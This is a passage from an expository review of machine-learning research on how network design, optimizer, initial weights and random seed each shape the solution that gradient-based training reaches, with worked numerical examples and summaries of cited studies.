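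Gunasekar and colleagues train both designs with the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−y(β·x)) over the examples. This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging β without limit, and the theorems describe the direction in which β grows. In fully connected networks of any depth, β grows in the direction of the largest-margin classifier in the l2 norm. In networks with one convolutional layer and a fully connected output layer, β grows in the direction of the classifier whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest l1 norm, among those with y(β·x) ≥ 1 for every example.

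In both designs, multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies β by a power of that constant. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that in all networks with this property, gradient descent heads towards weights with a small sum of squares, subject to y(β·x) ≥ 1. More exactly, it heads towards a stationary point of this minimization problem, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. The rule is the same for every such design, but the sum of squares needed to produce a given β depends on the design.

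A simpler "diagonal" network has a separate hidden unit for each input, so each overall weight is a product of two weights. To make a product of 9, the network can use 3 and 3, with a sum of squares of 18, or 1 and 9, with a sum of 82. Factors of equal size always give the smallest sum of squares, which is twice the absolute value of the product. The smallest possible total for the whole network is therefore twice the l1 norm of the overall weights β.

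In a fully connected network, one hidden unit can collect all the inputs, and the smallest possible sum of squared weights is twice the l2 norm of β. Producing β = (3, 4) takes a sum of at least 14 in the diagonal network and 10 in the fully connected one. Producing β = (0, 5) takes at least 10 in both. Minimizing the sum therefore selects (0, 5) over (3, 4) in the diagonal network, but the two solutions tie in the fully connected one.

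A convolutional network acts as a diagonal network on Fourier coefficients, because applying a filter at every position of a signal multiplies each of the signal's Fourier coefficients by the matching coefficient of the filter. Each Fourier coefficient of β is thus a product of one number from each layer, and the smallest sum of squared weights for two layers is twice the l1 norm of these coefficients. Minimizing over the weights does not automatically minimize the corresponding norm of the classifier, since a stationary point for the weights need not be one for β, so Gunasekar and colleagues prove the result for each design separately.

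Adding convolutional layers strengthens the preference. With L layers, a different penalty replaces the l1 norm. It is calculated by raising the size of each Fourier coefficient to the power 2/L, adding the results and raising the sum to the power L/2. For four layers, the coefficients (1, 1) have a penalty of 4 and (2, 0) have a penalty of 2, although both have an l1 norm of 2. Gradient descent then reaches a stationary point that may not be the best solution overall.

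This effect of depth depends on the loss as well as the design. Woodworth and colleagues trained their model on squared error, and in the limit of small starting weights it minimized the l1 norm at every depth.

### Three designs on one training example

In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) treat all three designs as special cases of one kind of network, in which a fixed table of numbers determines how the layers combine. They tested the theory on two-layer networks with the single input (1, 2) and the correct answer 1. Multiplying their results by five gives the end points for the example with the answer 5.

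From very small starting weights, the fully connected network ends at (1, 2), the diagonal network at (0, 2.5) and the convolutional network at (1.67, 1.67). The Fourier coefficients of the convolutional solution are 2.36 and 0, so their l1 norm is 2.36. The same norm is 2.83 for (1, 2) and 3.54 for (0, 2.5). On the new input (1, 0), the three networks output 1, 0 and 1.67.

This experiment also addresses the worry that two designs can't start from identical weights. Yun and colleagues chose the starting weights so that all three networks began as the same function, but the networks still followed different paths.

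Yun and colleagues conclude that engineers can use the theory to build a network in which gradient descent will favour solutions that are sparse after a chosen transformation of the inputs, such as the Fourier transform.

The theorems have limits that matter for real networks. Gunasekar and colleagues assume, without proof, that the loss falls to zero and that the weights and slopes settle into fixed directions. Yun and colleagues removed some of these assumptions. They also claimed to have removed the one about the direction of the slopes, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in their argument.

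The convolutional result also requires filters as wide as the whole input, while practical networks use much narrower ones. For a two-layer network with one training example, Yun and colleagues show that a single-weight filter again gives the largest l2 margin. A two-weight filter gives a β proportional to a smoothed copy of the example if neighbouring inputs tend to agree in sign, and to a sharpened copy if they tend to differ. The solution a convolutional network finds thus depends on its filter width, and for intermediate widths no familiar norm describes that solution.

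The fully connected result is also limited to networks with one output. With several outputs, β becomes a matrix, and Gunasekar and colleagues point out that gradient descent already favours a different solution with two layers than with one. They suspect that adding more layers would make the matrix even simpler.

Finally, the theorems about classification describe training that never ends, where the starting weights have no influence on the final direction. But when Yun and colleagues trained small classifiers for two million steps, until the loss was about 0.00001, the results still depended heavily on the starting weights.

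The training procedure can also produce these preferences. In the two-weight example, coordinate descent on plain weights ends at (0, 2.5), the same solution that gradient descent reaches on the diagonal network when it starts from tiny weights. The design determines how large the weights must be to produce each function, but gradient descent favours small weights. Researchers can check how much of the preference remains without gradient descent by drawing weights at random instead of training them.

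### Starting size in nonlinear networks

No theorem gives an exact penalty like Q for the networks people use, but in experiments the size of the starting weights has similar effects. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on pictures of handwritten digits. They multiplied the standard starting weights by different factors and tuned the learning rate for each. Every network classified all the training pictures correctly, but the error on new pictures was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. When they trained only the output layer and left the hidden layer at its random starting weights, the error was 2.7%.

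When the weights start large, small relative changes are enough to fit the data, so the hidden units hardly change what they respond to. Researchers call this the kernel regime. In the rich regime, the weights start small and the units have to learn new features. With weights of the standard starting size, the digit network was just outside the kernel regime, as was a deeper convolutional network that Woodworth and colleagues trained on colour photographs.

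The size of the initial weights affects which kind of solution these networks find, not just how strongly they favour one kind. When Woodworth and colleagues fitted a ReLU network to points on a graph, small initial weights gave straight lines between neighbouring points, while large ones gave smooth curves whose shape depended on the relative sizes of the weights in the two layers. Both kinds of fit are natural for this design, and the initialization determined which one the network learned. The digit networks also shared a design, task and optimizer, and their errors differed because of the training procedure.

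### Learning in stages

Newer theory extends the argument about design to nonlinear networks by following the order in which they learn. When training starts from small weights, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly and then flattens again. The flat stretches can occur near saddle points, where all the slopes are zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains these stages for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. The paper proves that for every point where training could stop in a narrow network, a wider network of the same design has a matching point that computes the same function. For instance, we can construct the matching point by adding a unit whose weights are all zero, or by copying an existing unit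 and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies. The best solution for a network with one unit usually becomes a saddle point in a network with more units, because the extra units make it possible to reduce the loss further.

A wide network can provably behave like a narrow one for long periods. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so gradient flow keeps them identical and they act as one unit. When training passes near such arrangements, the solution has one effective unit, then two, then three, until the network fits the data.

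Depending on the design, a "unit" can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that each design has its own measure of simplicity. ReLU networks first learn functions with few bends, convolutional networks those that need few filters, and attention models those that need few heads. A function that is simple for one design may require many units in another, so two designs that both prefer simple solutions can prefer different ones. This qualifies the explanation that networks of all designs converge because they share a bias towards simplicity.

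Two mechanisms can separate the stages, and the network's design determines which one operates. In fully connected and convolutional linear networks, the data separate the stages. Weights grow exponentially in every direction that helps predict the answers, at a rate set by how strongly that direction correlates with the answers. If the correlation is twice as strong in one direction as in another, the weights in the first grow 10,000-fold in the time the weights in the second grow 100-fold, which is the same squared relation as in the two-weight example.

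In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, differences between the starting weights separate the stages. Growth resembles the equation dv/dt = v², under which larger values grow faster than smaller ones. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.005, the second is still just below 0.01 when the first reaches 1. The random seed therefore determines which head learns first.

Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to predict how each design would respond to changes, and simulations matched their predictions. Adding units to the fully connected linear network had little effect on its plateaus. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together. Making all the patterns in the data equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention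 model.

Zhang and colleagues expect that networks using the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of ReLU generally do not learn in these stages. Such networks begin much as linear networks do, but units with proportional weights do not stay proportional, so nothing guides training towards the one-unit solution. The stages also fade as the starting weights get larger, and with large random weights they generally disappear, whatever the design.

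This is weaker support for the design view than the linear theorems provide. Zhang and colleagues prove their results about saddle points for deep networks too, but they analyse the course of training only in two-layer networks, mainly linear and quadratic ones. For ReLU and deeper networks, they rely on simulations and conjecture. Their theory also describes the order of learning but gives no exact rule for the final solution. It does not cover the single-output linear networks that Gunasekar and colleagues studied, because one unit can already express every function those networks can, which leaves no later stages of learning to describe. The two sets of results therefore support the design view separately, and neither explains the other.

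In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how gradient descent in these networks leaves the saddle point where all weights are zero. They prove that along the best escape route, a single pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, it is stronger than any other pattern by a factor of at least the fourth root of ℓ, or 2 in the sixteenth layer. They suggest that the networks visit more saddle points afterwards, but their proof covers only the first escape.

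The task can also control the stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, relate the training time of fully connected networks to the "leap" of the function they have to learn, roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network must combine at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those already in use, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that, with d inputs in total, training time grows roughly as d² for leaps of up to 2 and as d³ for a leap of 3. With 100 inputs, the same design would then take roughly 100 times as long to learn a function with a leap of 3 as one with a leap of 2. They prove a version of the conjecture for certain functions and two-layer networks.

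Most of the theory in this section assumes gradient flow or very small steps, while practical training uses larger steps and random batches. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that the randomness from batches can erase structure that depends on the starting weights, whereas training that resembles gradient flow may preserve it. The size of the starting weights could then matter less in practice than in the two-weight example, and the size and noise of the training steps could matter more.

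## The view that the training procedure decides the solution

Even if some choice of weights would make a network compute a given function, gradient descent may never find those weights. Pascanu and colleagues therefore distinguish realizable functions, which a design can express, from reachable functions, which training can find. In one of their examples, a recurrent network with the right weights can in theory carry out any computation that a computer can. To learn some of these computations, however, gradient descent would have to cross regions where the slopes are almost zero and it makes little progress. Recurrent networks may therefore be able to learn far fewer functions than they can express.

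Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer helps determine which functions are reachable, so changing it can change the kind of solution as well as the speed of training. They think researchers overlook this because they are used to thinking about convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl. If such a loss has a single lowest point, every optimizer that works ends there. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and different optimizers can end at different ones.

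A convex loss can leave the optimizer a choice too, as in the two-weight example, where the lowest points form a line.

### How a preconditioner changes the end point

Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same learning rate. A preconditioned optimizer first multiplies the list of slopes by a matrix P:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηP∇L(θₜ₋₁)

If P is diagonal, each weight gets its own step size. Off-diagonal entries let the slope for one weight affect the step for another.

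In that example, plain gradient descent from (0, 0) moves w₂ twice as far as w₁ and ends at (1, 2). If P makes the steps for w₁ four times as large, the direction becomes (4, 2) and training ends at (2.5, 1.25). This is the perfect fit nearest to the start if squared changes in w₁ count a quarter as much as squared changes in w₂.

Adam adjusts a diagonal P during training by dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's slopes. If we ignore the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, the division here cancels the factor of two, so both weights move by the same amount and training ends at (1.67, 1.67). Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest l∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. The convolutional network in the previous section reached the same point with gradient descent, so changing the optimizer can have the same effect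 as changing the design.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves similar results for a broad class of nonlinear classifiers. Gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the l2 norm of the weights, while Adam favours a large margin relative to their l∞ norm. The proof for Adam leaves out the small constant and assumes that the learning rate falls during training.

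*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reviews related results for training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. If AdamW settles on a solution, the largest weight in that solution is within a certain limit. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, instead limits how far any layer can stretch its input. These results compare optimizers on the same design, so the design can't explain the differences.

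### The same bias as a design or as an optimizer

Pascanu and colleagues use Powerpropagation, a method that Schwarz and colleagues published in 2021, as an example of a bias that could belong to either the network design or the training procedure. The method replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α is greater than 1, and trains φ. Weights near zero then hardly move, so training relies on the larger ones, and engineers can later delete many small weights with little effect on the output. Pascanu and colleagues propose instead leaving the network as it is and multiplying each slope by a power of the weight's size, |θ|^β.

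The squared weights from the previous section show why this works. If w = u², gradient flow changes u at the rate −2u ∂L/∂w, and so

dw/dt = 2u · du/dt = −4u² ∂L/∂w = −4w ∂L/∂w

This is gradient flow on the plain weight w with a preconditioner of 4w. Starting from 0.01, plain weights with this optimizer would follow the same path as the squared weights and end at the same point, (0.16, 2.42). The match is exact only for infinitely small steps.

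Some of the best evidence for the design view can be restated as evidence about optimizers, and vice versa. Pascanu and colleagues do not dispute the objection that a reparameterized network could do anything a new optimizer can, but they answer that some biases are easier to build into an optimizer. Someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can also change the optimizer, while the model's design is already fixed.

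A bias built into the design may also depend on the optimizer. Powerpropagation becomes much less effective with standard Adam, which enlarges the small steps the method relies on. Powerpropagation's inventors had to modify Adam to keep the effect.

### Shampoo and forgetting

Gradient descent computes the slope for each weight as if the other weights were fixed. Suppose a network outputs w₁ + w₂ and its output is 2 too low. Raising either weight by 2 would fix the error, but raising both would make the output 2 too high. Pascanu and colleagues suspect that repeated overshooting and correction spreads a network's representation over more dimensions than it needs. A preconditioner with off-diagonal entries can reduce the overshoot because it accounts for how changing one weight affects the slope for another. They expect an optimizer with such a preconditioner to produce more compact representations,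 which would leave more room for later tasks.

Pascanu and colleagues tested this with Shampoo, which has a preconditioner of this kind. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of the MNIST handwritten digits in turn, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. For each of ten seeds, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from identical weights. After the third version, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across all three. Because they had stopped training on each task according to its test error, Pascanu and colleagues attribute this advantage to less forgetting. In networks with 100 hidden units, Shampoo's representations also varied along fewer independent directions.

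In another experiment, they trained a two-layer network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on images of the digits 0 and 1, then one epoch on 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo still recognized some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not reduce the forgetting, which suggests that it was not simply due to Adam taking steps that were too large.

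Both experiments keep the network design fixed, and the one with shuffled pixels also keeps the starting weights fixed, so they test the optimizer's effect more directly than most of the evidence for this view. But they are small, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments. The results also don't show that the compact representations caused the reduction in forgetting.

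### Learning rates and clusters of representations

Changing one optimizer setting can alter a network's representation. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared 200 convolutional networks of identical design, trained to classify the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The networks had different starting weights and learning rates.

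The researchers compared the networks' eighth layers using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of one network's units that correlates best with a weighted sum of the other's, then repeatedly finds the next best pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The distance between two networks is 1 minus an average of these correlations, with more weight on the sums that account for more of the layer's activity. Two networks can therefore have a distance of zero even if none of their individual units match.

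The 200 networks fell into five clusters, one far from the other four. The clusters corresponded to the learning rate, although all the networks had similar training losses. The starting weights also varied, so the effect of the learning rate was large enough to detect despite the random differences between runs.

An earlier study had grouped the networks by comparing their errors on new images with how well they kept working as researchers removed more and more filters. Its groups matched the five clusters almost perfectly, so the clusters are unlikely to have come from a quirk of the similarity measure.

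Many, but not all, of the networks had similar accuracy on new images, so some clusters may partly reflect differences in accuracy. Morcos and colleagues could not say what distinguished the solutions. They also found that design affects how much solutions vary. When they trained groups of five networks from different starting weights, wider networks ended up with representations more similar to one another.

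### Meta-learned initial weights

The initial weights are part of the training procedure too, and researchers can tune them instead of drawing them at random. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked whether tuning them could give networks of different designs the same inductive bias. They used meta-learning, which uses many related tasks to find initial weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly.

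Their method, Meta-SGD, takes one of the practice tasks and makes a single training step from the current starting weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

Here α is a list with a separate learning rate for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Meta-SGD then measures the loss of the new weights θ′ on other examples from the same task and adjusts both θ and α to reduce that loss. It repeats this for thousands of tasks.

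If the answer in every practice task for the two-weight network is some multiple of the first input, and the second input is irrelevant, Meta-SGD could learn the starting weights (0, 0) and the learning rates (0.5, 0). For the example with input (1, 2) and answer 5, the slopes are (−10, −20), and a single step leads to the weights (5, 0). These weights are the right solution for this family of tasks, and the preference for them comes entirely from the practice tasks.

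Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models of four designs: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember). They meta-trained 16 sizes of each design for 10,000 rounds, continued with the size that did best on validation tasks, and repeated this for ten seeds. In the tests, the meta-trained networks took one step on each new task. The comparison networks had the same designs and sizes but started from random weights and took up to 200 steps with AdamW.

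In the concept task, networks saw objects with four features, such as colour and size, and had to learn a rule like "red and small" from a few labelled examples. In the arithmetic task, they had to learn from examples to predict the remainder when numbers from 0 to 99 are divided by an unknown number, the modulus. The handwriting task used Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. Networks saw five examples of each of 20 new characters and then had to classify further examples. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

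The table gives results for inputs shown as images, with five examples in the concept task and 20 in the arithmetic tasks. Errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The randomly initialized networks took 200 steps in the concept and handwriting tasks and ten in the arithmetic tasks, where more steps led to overfitting.

| Test | Starting weights | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
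|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concepts (accuracy) | Random | 64% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| | Meta-learned | 82% | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| Even moduli after practice on odd ones (error) | Random | 35.1 | 35.4 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| | Meta-learned | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 2.48 |
| New alphabets (accuracy) | Random | 29% | 74% | 8% | 12% |
| | Meta-learned | 75% | 95% | 26% | 90% |
| Moduli 21–40 after practice on 1–20 (error) | Random | 60.1 | 55.9 | 57.6 | 49.5 |
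| | Meta-learned | 62.3 | 65.6 | 89.4 | 79.6 |

On the concept task, meta-learning cut the gap between the best and worst designs from about 8 percentage points to 3.5. On the even moduli, the gap fell from about 27 to 1.6, although the worst design's error was still nearly three times the best one's. On handwriting, transformers almost caught up with convolutional networks, and fully connected networks did slightly better than convolutional networks that started from random weights. LSTMs improved much less, so the gap did not shrink.

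Every design failed on tasks far from the practice tasks. After practice on moduli up to 20, the errors on moduli from 21 to 40 ranged from 52 to 113, depending on the design, the input format and the number of examples. Always answering with the average remainder would give an error of about 80. In every comparison, the meta-trained networks did worse than networks of the same design trained for ten steps from random weights. Bencomo and colleagues plotted one LSTM's predictions, and the curves resembled those for the practice moduli, even though the new examples clearly did not fit them.

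Design also mattered more when the practice tasks were less varied. When networks were meta-trained only on ancient alphabets, transformers' scores on the handwriting test fell from 90% to 55%, while convolutional networks' scores fell only from 95% to 90%. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that initial weights can override the influence of design in some settings, but that large differences between designs remain when networks have to generalize to tasks very different from those they practiced on.

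Each comparison between random and meta-learned initial weights keeps the network design fixed, but also changes the learning rates and the number of steps. Meta-learning also adds information from thousands of other tasks, so some of the benefit comes from data rather than the procedure. The comparisons between designs measure only accuracy and error, and two meta-trained networks with the same score may still use different representations or algorithms.

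### Whether initial weights can stand in for a design

A defender of the design view can object that tuned starting weights may carry a design's bias in another form. For example, a fully connected network could start with copies of one small filter at every position and zeros everywhere else. It would then compute the same function as a convolutional network at the start of training. On this account, Bencomo and colleagues moved the bias of a suitable design into the starting weights, and that bias still decided which solution training found.

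Proponents of this view reply that a bias that can be moved in this way does not depend on the design. Bencomo and colleagues' networks also acquired their biases from practice tasks, without copying another design. If several designs can acquire much the same bias from the same practice, a network's design is not enough to predict what it will learn.

But training can undo a bias in the starting weights more easily than one in the design. A convolutional network keeps its shared weights equal throughout training, whereas weights that only start out as copies can begin to differ at the first step of gradient descent. This may partly explain why convolutional networks did better after meta-training only on ancient alphabets. Designs that did well from random weights also tended to benefit more from meta-training. The results therefore support the training view mainly for tasks similar to those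 used to tune the starting weights.

### Evolved and gradient-trained networks

Kumar and colleagues compared gradient-trained networks with evolved ones, including the one that draws the skull, from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A separate small network drew each picture. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered the chosen networks at random, changing their weights and sometimes adding units or connections. The search had no target picture.

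The evolved networks had irregular wiring, so Kumar and colleagues rebuilt each one as an ordinary layered network that performed exactly the same computation. They then trained the same layered design from new random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The networks in the final comparison therefore have the same design.

In the evolved network that draws a skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved representation "unified" and "factored", and the trained one "fractured" and "entangled". They found the same contrast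 for a butterfly and an apple, and fractured representations also appeared in networks that used only ReLU units.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, and later generations built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized for the finished picture from the start and learned the two sides separately.

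This comparison does not isolate the effect of using evolution instead of gradient descent, because the evolutionary search also started with small networks and developed its own wiring, and people guided it towards pictures they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which NEAT had to reproduce finished Picbreeder images without human guidance. Its networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Searching without a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

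The wiring may also matter. When Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the skull network's original wiring, all three attempts failed to reproduce the picture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved weights with values of 0 or 1, which encode the wiring, then reset the other weights and trained them with Adam. This worked better, producing some symmetrical features, but the network never reached the evolved solution.

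Do and colleagues also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, retraining it each time. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly. To score the result, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three other pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights, so it mattered which connections remained as well as how many. Training with Muon gave better scores than training with Adam, which suggests that network design and the optimizer both affect the solution.

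These internal differences can affect what happens when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand to compute y = |x| so that one weight controlled the slope on both sides of zero. They compared these with networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent. They repeatedly trained both kinds towards a different slope and back, using only positive inputs, then tested them on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images.

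Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks with an extra loss term that rewarded copying the unified representations, and this reduced forgetting too. So changing the training procedure can produce some of the benefit without evolution. The protection has limits, because gradient descent also broke the symmetry of the hand-built networks when the new slope was too far from the old one.

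## The view that identical training setups still leave several solutions open

An experimenter who fixes the task, the design and the training procedure still has to choose a random seed, which sets the starting weights. How much that choice matters depends on where the perfect fits lie. In the example with two weights, they form a single line, so networks that start close together end close together. If the perfect fits lie in separate regions, a small difference at the start can determine which region a network reaches.

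Turner and colleagues studied a recurrent network with two units, which has to move its state from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In the simplest version, the network is linear and takes two steps, multiplying its state by the same 2 × 2 matrix each time. A matrix that turns the state by 45 degrees works, because two turns make 90. A matrix that turns it by 225 degrees also works, because two turns make 450, a full circle plus 90. The first network passes through (0.71, 0.71) and the second through (−0.71, −0.71).

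There are many other solutions, but each puts the state either above or below the horizontal axis after the first step, since a state on the axis at that point would stay on it. To get from one of these two families to the other, the weights would have to pass through values that fail the task. If the two networks run for a third step, they also end at opposite points, the first at (−0.71, 0.71) and the second at (0.71, −0.71).

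Turner and colleagues then added a tanh function, let the network run longer and trained 10,000 copies from random weights. Some settled near the target, some cycled back to it repeatedly, and others passed through it and then decayed to zero.

### Counting the solutions of recurrent networks

Larger networks have too many weights to map in this way, so Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph of its dynamics. They ran a trained network for a long time without input, sent in the task's pulses at the points where the task allows them, and followed the resulting states. They treated two paths as one when the distance between them became small compared with the speed of the moving state. Each node in the graph is a set of states, and each arrow is a pulse or the passage of time. They then merged nodes until only the differences that affect inputs and outputs remained. An endless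 cycle, for instance, becomes a node with an arrow back to itself. The graph leaves out how long each stage lasts.

They did this for 400 plain ("vanilla") recurrent networks on each of three tasks. When the task was to reproduce the interval between two pulses, four graphs covered 93% of the networks. When it was to compare two intervals, four graphs covered 88%. When it was to compare the heights of two pulses, the eight most common graphs covered only 69%.

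The graphs show why the two interval networks described earlier fail on long intervals. The one that emits its pulse too soon starts a countdown at the first pulse and resets it at the second, so the countdown can run out before a late second pulse. The one that falls into a cycle keeps time during the first interval by moving around a loop. Networks that compare pulse heights also differ in how they store the first pulse. Some hold a nearly constant state for each height, while others hold a different oscillation for each.

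The 400 networks for each task had between 20 and 50 units, so some of the variety may come from differences in their size. Size cannot explain variety among the two-unit networks.

Turner and colleagues also trained LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler recurrent design with gates) to reproduce intervals. Some types of solution appeared in all three designs, but at different rates. The most common type among the GRUs appeared in none of the 400 vanilla networks. Design therefore changed how likely each solution was and may have ruled some out, but it did not narrow the possibilities to one.

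How much solutions vary also depends on the task. Turner and colleagues found that networks' solutions differed only in degree on a task where the network has to add up one of two input streams, depending on a context signal. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) had earlier found that thousands of networks solved this task in essentially the same way. Turner and colleagues suggest that such tasks leave less room for different solutions because they require a meaningful output at every moment, whereas their own three tasks require one only at the end.

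Varying the seed may still understate the range of solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trains networks one after another, penalizing each for activity that is linearly predictable from the earlier networks. The resulting networks keep information in constantly changing patterns rather than in the stable states that ordinary solutions use, and some do better on difficult inputs outside the training distribution. The network design and the task allow these solutions, but ordinary training did not find them with any seed the researchers tried.

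### What makes solutions more or less varied

Neuroscientists use "degeneracy" to describe both different solutions to one task and different biological circuits that do the same job. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured degeneracy in 3,400 recurrent networks, trained in groups of 50 from different random weights. All the networks within a group reached about the same low training loss.

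To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or of the delay within them and recorded how much the networks' errors varied. To compare weights, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance. For dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a matrix A that predicts the next state from the current one, and calculated

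d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection and the bars denote the square root of the summed squared entries. Two networks whose activity circles at 10 degrees per step have a distance of zero, even if the circles lie in different planes. If one of them circles at 20 degrees per step, no choice of C removes the difference.

The table shows what happened to each group of networks as Huang and colleagues increased one factor at a time.

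| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Strength of feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Number of units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row supports the counting argument behind the task view, since harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike. But their weights ended further apart. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to feature learning, because harder tasks move the weights further from their random starting points.

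The third row holds only if feature learning is equally strong at every width. Widening an ordinary network also pushes it towards the kernel regime, where its features hardly change, and this can make the dynamics more varied. Huang and colleagues therefore scaled the weights and learning rates to keep the strength of feature learning constant.

All these factors belong to the task, the design or the training procedure, so the other three views help explain how much is left to chance. However, the averages do not show whether networks fall into distinct types. The networks in a group could become more alike on average while still using two different algorithms, and Huang and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

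### Fine-tuned language models that differ on new sentences

Seeds can also matter when almost all the starting weights are the same. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

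All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the kind used in training. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of these examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the second sentence reuses the words of the first will wrongly label the second as implied by the first. Accuracy on such swaps of subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. On sentences with an added phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

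The models agreed on many other sentence types, including some that nearly all got wrong. For example, none scored above 4% on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Random guessing would score 50%, so even the better models had learned only part of the grammar. The seed affected how much each model relied on word overlap, but almost all relied on it to some extent.

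McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training could equally well reach, and that small random differences determine which one it reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that models that used syntax and models that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins, with higher loss between them, like the two families of matrices above.

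Small differences between seeds may mean much less, because a model can do slightly better on one test just by happening to suit its examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) examines this with 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over all possible examples was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Luck with the test examples could explain much of the narrow range on McCoy and colleagues' standard test, but it could hardly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

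### A lottery in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining, but suspected that doing so would make the models vary even more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested the effect of pretraining seeds in a small artificial world. They pretrained 278 transformers of the same design on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a number, so a network had to learn the map from the statements.

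They then fine-tuned every network on the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both regions, which requires a single map of the world.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and the median accuracy on new examples from within one region was 89%. On the mixed examples, the networks' best accuracies ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 networks, 216 did no better than 20.5%, a level that Yang and Park set just above what networks without a joint map can reach. The tenth of the networks with the lowest pretraining loss contained two of the 15 that scored 30% or more, about as many as a random tenth would.

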